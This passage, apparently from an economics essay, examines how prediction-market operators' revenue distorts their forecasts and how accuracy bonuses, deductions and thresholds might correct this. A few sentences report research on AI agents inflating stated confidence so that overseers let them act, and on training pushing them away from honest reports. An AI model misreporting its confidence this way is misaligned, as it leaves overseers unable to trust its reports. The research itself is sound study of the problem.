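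The public channel in Chitra and colleagues' auction would help with both problems. If traders posted their orders where the operator couldn't remove them, everyone could see which ones it failed to execute. Traders would have to seal the orders first, or others could copy them. But the channel wouldn't help anyone the operator had never allowed to open an account, and it wouldn't reveal which questions the operator had buried at the bottom of its app.

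Data from many customers could expose a pattern in refusals that look innocent individually, as the Massachusetts comparison of betting limits with closing line value did. Akbarpour and Li similarly note that bidders in online advertising auctions might detect cheating statistically because the auctions repeat so often. A trader who knows only her own account has far too little data to detect such patterns.

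The operator can't safely settle a question about a televised match by recording the wrong winner, because everyone can see the error. If the question is ambiguous, though, the operator can defend whichever ruling benefits it more.

An operator that settles questions with AI could reduce its discretion by making a sealed commitment to the exact model, instructions and list of sources before trading opens. It would reveal these afterwards so that others could rerun the model. This would show that the operator hadn't changed the settings after seeing who stood to win, but not that the settings were fair. Outsiders could repeat the ruling only if they had access to the model and it gave the same answer each time.

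Lovén and colleagues also consider removing the operator's motive by having someone else handle settlement and making the operator's income independent of the payments. Their guarantee fails if the operator owns any stake in the party that collects the revenue. This condition is much stricter than the CFTC's proposed test for trading affiliates, which depends on who controls a company. Lovén and colleagues' approach also leaves open who would run the market. Akbarpour and Li observe that auctioneers usually work for a share of the sale price because running an auction well takes effort, so it is hard to hire someone who is both neutral and motivated.

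### Checkable rules chosen for revenue

Credibility means that an operator has no reason to break its rules secretly, but the rules may still be bad for the forecast. In the earlier example, where the operator keeps the fees and a sponsor covers the losses, the operator could publish its most profitable fee of about 14.5 cents a share, charge exactly that and let anyone audit the log. The price would still stop well short of the informed trader's belief. The operator could just as openly set b so low that nobody would pay for research.

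Akbarpour and Li's ascending auction has the same weakness. The auctioneer in the example won't place fake bids because her reserve price of $50 already maximizes her revenue. But if nobody values the item at more than $40, she keeps it, even though a bidder would have bought it for less than the reserve. The weakness is greater under Sornwanee's stricter test. With a single buyer whose value lies anywhere between $0 and $100, the only auction that passes is a fixed price of $50, which is what a monopolist would charge.

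A bookmaker's posted odds pass Akbarpour and Li's test. The customer sees the price of a ticket before she buys, pays that price and would notice any other charge. The bookmaker never promised that the odds would match its own estimate, so shading them breaks no rule. Shading would be a detectable violation only if the bookmaker promised to post its honest forecast and customers could find out what that forecast was. The bookmaker could seal its estimate in a commitment before posting the odds, but it could also seal the shaded number instead.

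## Paying the operator for accuracy

An operator may follow all its published rules but have chosen them to maximize its earnings at the forecast's expense. A sponsor who wants a good forecast could pay the operator a bonus for accuracy. In an LMSR market, the bonus works only above a certain size. If the operator posts its own number, as a bookmaker does, the usual kinds of bonus reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

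### The threshold for an LMSR operator

By the loss identity, an LMSR operator earns b[ln p0(ω) − ln pT(ω)], where p0 and pT are the opening and closing prices and ω is the outcome. Suppose a sponsor adds B ln pT(ω), which is B times the log score of the closing price. The operator's total is then

(B − b) ln pT(ω) + b ln p0(ω).

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so B ln pT(ω) is a fine that shrinks as the forecast improves. The sponsor can turn it into a bonus by adding a fixed sum, which doesn't change the operator's incentives. For example, adding B ln 2 makes the payment zero when a two-outcome market closes at 50 cents.

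The operator gains on average from a better closing forecast only if B exceeds b. If B equals b, the closing price doesn't affect the operator's payoff, which is just the score of its opening price. The operator would then open honestly and have no stake in what the traders did. If B is less than b, it still gains when the market closes further from the truth. These results follow from the loss identity, so they hold whatever the traders know.

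In the table, b = 100, the market opens at 50 cents, and informed traders move the price to the true chance of 80%.

| Bonus weight B | Average bonus | Average loss to traders | Operator's average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $19.27 | −$19.27 |
| 50 | $9.64 | $19.27 | −$9.64 |
| 100 | $19.27 | $19.27 | $0 |
| 150 | $28.91 | $19.27 | +$9.64 |

A sponsor who ran the market itself would pay $19.27 for the same information, so at B = 150 the operator's cooperation costs the sponsor an extra $9.64. The bonus also changes some of the operator's earlier choices. If traders have wrongly moved the price from 50 to 80 cents, an operator without a bonus gains $22.31 on average by closing the market at that price. At B = 150 it would lose $11.16, so it waits for somebody to correct the price.

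The operator gives up its bounded loss in exchange. At B = 150 it can gain at most $34.66, but it loses $195.60 if traders push Yes down to 1 cent and Yes occurs, and it would lose more at a lower price. The sponsor could cap the fine, but the operator would then have no incentive to keep an error from growing once the fine reached the cap.

The threshold applies to price changes that outsiders make. When an affiliate moves the price, its losses and the market maker's gains cancel, so only the bonus affects the owner's profit. Without the bonus, a late push from 60 to 70 cents costs the owner nothing unless somebody corrects it. With the bonus, it costs $3.39 on average at B = 150. Even a small bonus therefore gives the owner a reason to correct the closing price through its affiliate. But if B is below b, the owner would rather make the correction itself than let informed outsiders in.

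Fees raise the threshold. If a change improves the average log score by Δ but costs the operator φ in fees, the operator gains from it only when

B > b + φ/Δ.

The 2-cent fee stops the price at 78 cents instead of 80. Dropping it would cost the operator $2.53 in fees and improve the average log score by only 0.0012, so B would have to exceed about 2,200 for the operator to prefer no fee to a 2-cent fee. Even at that weight, the operator would earn more by cutting the fee to about 1 cent than by dropping it. A small fee brings in revenue roughly in proportion to its size but harms accuracy in proportion to its square, so at any B some small fee is more profitable than none.

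An exchange that only matches orders loses no money to its traders, so b drops out of the condition. Its bonus only has to outweigh the fees, though these may be very large on a popular question.

### An operator that posts its own number

Now take an operator that publishes a forecast r and earns γh(r) from revenue or engagement. The function h describes how those earnings depend on the posted number, and γ is their weight (not the discount factor of the training examples). A sponsor pays it B times a quadratic score. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on r, its average payoff is

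γh(r) − B(r − π)²,

which is highest where

r = π + γh′(r)/(2B).

Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast earns the operator 1 cent, so that γh′ = 1, and B = 10. The forecast is then 5 points too high. The exaggeration earns 5 cents and costs 2.5 cents in score. Doubling B halves the error to 2.5 points, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take B = 500. No finite B eliminates the error, because a very small exaggeration lowers the score by almost nothing but still earns 1 cent per point.

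Other scores have the same weakness. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives a general formula for smooth scores that are strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report has the highest average score. To a first approximation, the error is the slope of the outside gain divided by the curvature of the score. With a log score of weight 10, the error in the example would be about 2.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and half a percentage point for one with a 5% chance. The quadratic score would let the operator report 10% for the rarer event, so the log score protects forecasts of rare events much better.

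A reader can sometimes undo the distortion. If every forecast is 5 points too high, she can subtract 5. The correction is different if the operator earns the most from close contests, as Kalshi does on each contract. An operator with fee income of 2.5r(1 − r) dollars and B = 10 would post 74% when it believed 80%, and 82% when it believed 90%. The reader could recover its belief by multiplying the posted number by 1.25 and subtracting 12.5 points, but only if she knew both the fee income and the bonus.

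A larger bonus also makes the remaining distortion harder to prove. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that, unless the reports are close to 0 or 100%, detecting an error of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes, or roughly 400 for a 5-point error and 10,000 for a 1-point error.

Their paper derives the same distortion formula for AI agents that state how confident they are and gain when an overseer lets them act. It also covers systems that never calculate what a false report would earn. For a broad class of programs under the quadratic score, policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, would move a program away from honest reports even if it started with them. This fits the earlier experiments, in which models learned whatever was rewarded.

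### Taking back the outside gain

A sponsor that knows what the operator gains from its forecast can subtract that gain from the operator's payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. If the chance is high enough, the mayor will rent a banquet hall instead of using the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback for the rental.

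Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, the kickback is $50, and the forecaster earns $100 times the quadratic score. If she believes the chance of rain is 10%, reporting 40% costs her $9 on average but earns her the $50 kickback. Boutilier's compensation rule pays her the score minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision, so she loses $50 of pay whenever the mayor rents the hall. This cancels the kickback and makes honesty her best policy again. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision.

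The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as she can check afterwards which decision the mayor took. But the mayor needs to know the kickback quite precisely. If the mayor deducts $50 and the kickback is really $51, the remaining dollar is enough to cover the forecaster's loss from a lie of up to 10 points. Boutilier shows that such errors do limited harm to the mayor, because the forecaster lies only when it changes the decision, and near the threshold the mayor is almost indifferent between the hall and the park. A 10-point error might matter more to other people who read the forecast.

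An expert can also refuse to take part. If the kickback were $90 and the forecaster put the probability at 50%, she would earn $75 on average by taking part honestly. If she expected the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she would do better to stay out and collect the $90. The mayor would have to pay her more or find an expert with less at stake.

If the rule were applied to an operator, the sponsor would deduct from its payment all the revenue that depends on the posted forecast. The sponsor could find some of this revenue in audited accounts, since it needs to know only what the operator actually earned, not what another forecast would have earned it. But revenue can arrive months later from returning customers, or go to an affiliate. The operator would also want a fixed payment at least as large as the revenue it gave up.

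Boutilier also considers paying several experts through a shared scoring rule. He finds that when the experts care about the decision, the sponsor can no longer pay only for the total improvement, and its subsidy generally has to grow in proportion to the number of experts.

### When the sponsor can't take it back

Often nobody can deduct the gain. Lovén and Tarkoma study this case, and their main result is that the reader's best response creates the distortion. A reader who wants to act only when an event is likely enough must treat forecasts above some threshold differently from those below it, which gives the forecaster a reason to report a forecast above the threshold.

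Suppose a city should buy flood barriers if the chance of a flood is at least 40%. The company that supplies the forecast earns $9 if the city buys, plus $100 times its quadratic score. If the city sets its threshold for buying at 40%, the company will report 40% whenever it believes the chance is between 10% and 40%. The city can instead set the threshold at 70%. A company that believes exactly 40% would then lose $9 in score payments by reporting 70%, which equals what it earns from the sale. It will therefore report at least 70% if its belief is higher than 40%, and report its actual belief if it is lower. The city makes the right decision every time, although the company reports 70% for every belief between 40% and 70%.

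Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar like this exists for every strictly proper score as long as the outside gain isn't too large. Here the limit is $36, above which a company that believed 40% could afford to report 100%. The city has to know how much the sale is worth relative to the bonus, but not how often floods are likely. The remedy doesn't help people who use the reported probability itself, such as an insurer setting a premium, a television audience, or most readers of a prediction market's prices.

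Of the proposed remedies, only separation fully restores honesty. It requires that the forecaster's reward depend on the forecast only through the score. A company could have one program run the market for revenue and another, rewarded only for accuracy, publish the forecast. The separation would fail if the company later replaced accurate forecasting programs with ones that drew more customers. Under enforced commitment, an outside body blocks false reports, so somebody has to be able to recognize them. Competition among forecasters makes lies easier to detect but doesn't reduce the gain from lying.

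A penalty with a sharp corner at the truth also works in the example of a marketplace operator that can alter the bids it receives. The fine is proportional to the size of the alteration rather than its square. If each point of exaggeration earns the operator 1 cent, a fine of 2 cents a point makes even the smallest exaggeration unprofitable. But this requires an auditor who can see the true bids. With a forecast, an auditor can see only whether the event happened, not its true probability, and a fine proportional to the gap between forecast and outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believed 60% would report 100%. The sharp penalty therefore suits duties that an auditor can check, such as charging the price that the cost function gives.

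*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision when forecasters have a stake in it. The possible distortion is at least the forecasters' total stake in the decision divided by the budget, times a measure of how strongly the decision responds to forecasts. The paper also designs payments that come close to this limit by concentrating the reward where the decision is most sensitive to forecasts. Asking more forecasters can also help. When the decision depends on an average of the forecasts, ten forecasters can distort it about a tenth as much as one with the same total stake and budget, but this advantage disappears if each new forecaster brings an equal stake of its own.

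Bribes are easier to stop. If an outsider with a stake in the forecast must pay forecasters to lie, a large enough budget for the mechanism makes the bribes cost more than the lie is worth to the outsider. This result doesn't apply to an operator's interest in its own revenue, because that interest isn't a bribe.

### How much accuracy a sponsor will buy

The natural person to pay the bonus is someone who will act on the forecast, like the farmer in Tetlock and Hahn (2007), *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*. She must decide how much effort to put into planting, and the best amount depends on rainfall, which weather experts can research at a cost. A market maker that had to break even would refuse to open a rainfall market, because only better-informed people would trade. The farmer opens one and accepts the loss, since she earns more from better planting than she loses to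 the experts.

To reward the experts, the operator makes the price respond less to their orders than an accurate forecast would, so the price she posts is not her best forecast. When she plants, she multiplies it by a number between 1 and 2 to correct for this. Even an operator that wants accuracy for its own use may therefore post a price that other readers should not treat as its best forecast.

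The farmer buys less information than would be best for everyone. Research uses only the experts' effort, but she must also pay their profits, which each expert keeps up by doing less research. Even a very large number of experts would gather only 79.4% of the best amount. Tetlock and Hahn add that she may buy even less if she ignores what better planting is worth to the people who eat her crops.

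The same neglect could be much greater for a public forecast. Suppose ten cities would each save $15 by using the market whose information costs $19.27. Together they would save $150, but no city would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to read a price that another had funded. At B = 150, the cost of a separate operator rises to $28.91.

A bonus can also be too small to make an honest operator do any work. At B = 150, the operator earns $9.64 from the informed trader's visit, so it won't spend $15 to attract her. B would have to be about 178 for it to do so. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, look for the payment rule that gives a forecaster the strongest reason to do research when the sponsor caps each payment. For yes-or-no questions, they find an optimal rule that pays the same for all reports on the same side of the starting estimate.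 If that estimate is 50%, a forecaster earns as much by reporting 60% as by reporting 90%. A sponsor with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between rewarding research and rewarding an exact number.

### Gaming the bonus

An operator can most easily earn an accuracy bonus by asking easy questions. With B = 150 and a payment of zero at 50 cents, a market on whether the sun will rise tomorrow earns the operator almost $104, though nobody learns anything. Paying for improvement over the operator's own opening price is no better. The operator's total becomes (B − b)[ln pT(ω) − ln p0(ω)], so an operator with B above b would gain by opening at a price it knew to be wrong. The sponsor needs a benchmark that the operator doesn't control, such as a rival's price, and should preferably choose the questions too.

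The operator can also benefit from timing. By the last minute of a football match, almost anyone can forecast the result, so a bonus based on the closing price rewards the operator for information that would have arrived anyway. The sponsor could instead base the bonus on the average score over the market's whole life. But a correction made with a tenth of the time left would then raise the bonus by only a tenth as much, while the market maker would still lose the full amount to the trader who made it. The operator would gain from that trade only if B exceeded ten times b.

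The payment date matters as well. A question about whether something will happen by December can settle as Yes in June, but it can't settle as No until the deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper score stops being proper if one outcome carries more weight, which happens when the forecaster prefers earlier payment and one outcome pays sooner. An operator that believes 60%, and values a No payment 10% less because it comes later, does best under the quadratic score by reporting 62.5%. An AI with the same belief, trained with a daily discount factor of 0.9, would report 97% if it had to wait 30 extra days for No. Paying on the same date for either outcome removes this error.

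Forecasting sites have made mistakes of this kind with human forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few entrants, encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold information. A sponsor that paid only the most accurate of several operators would create similar incentives.

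Caution can also distort forecasts. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes 75% can report that and receive either $93.75 or $43.75, or report 50% and receive $75 for certain. The honest report pays $81.25 on average, but an analyst who is cautious enough takes the $75. An operator with thousands of questions can mostly ignore this risk, but one with few questions might post prices too close to 50 cents.

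An operator that settles its own questions can earn the bonus by choosing the outcome. When Yes closes at 80 cents, an operator without a bonus makes more by recording No. At B = 150, it makes $69.31 more by recording Yes, so the bonus pays it to rule for whichever side its market favoured. If the market opened at 50 cents, the operator has no stake in the ruling only when B equals b, and then it also has no reason to improve the closing forecast. A sponsor that wants the operator to improve the forecast without having a stake in the ruling must have somebody else settle the questions.
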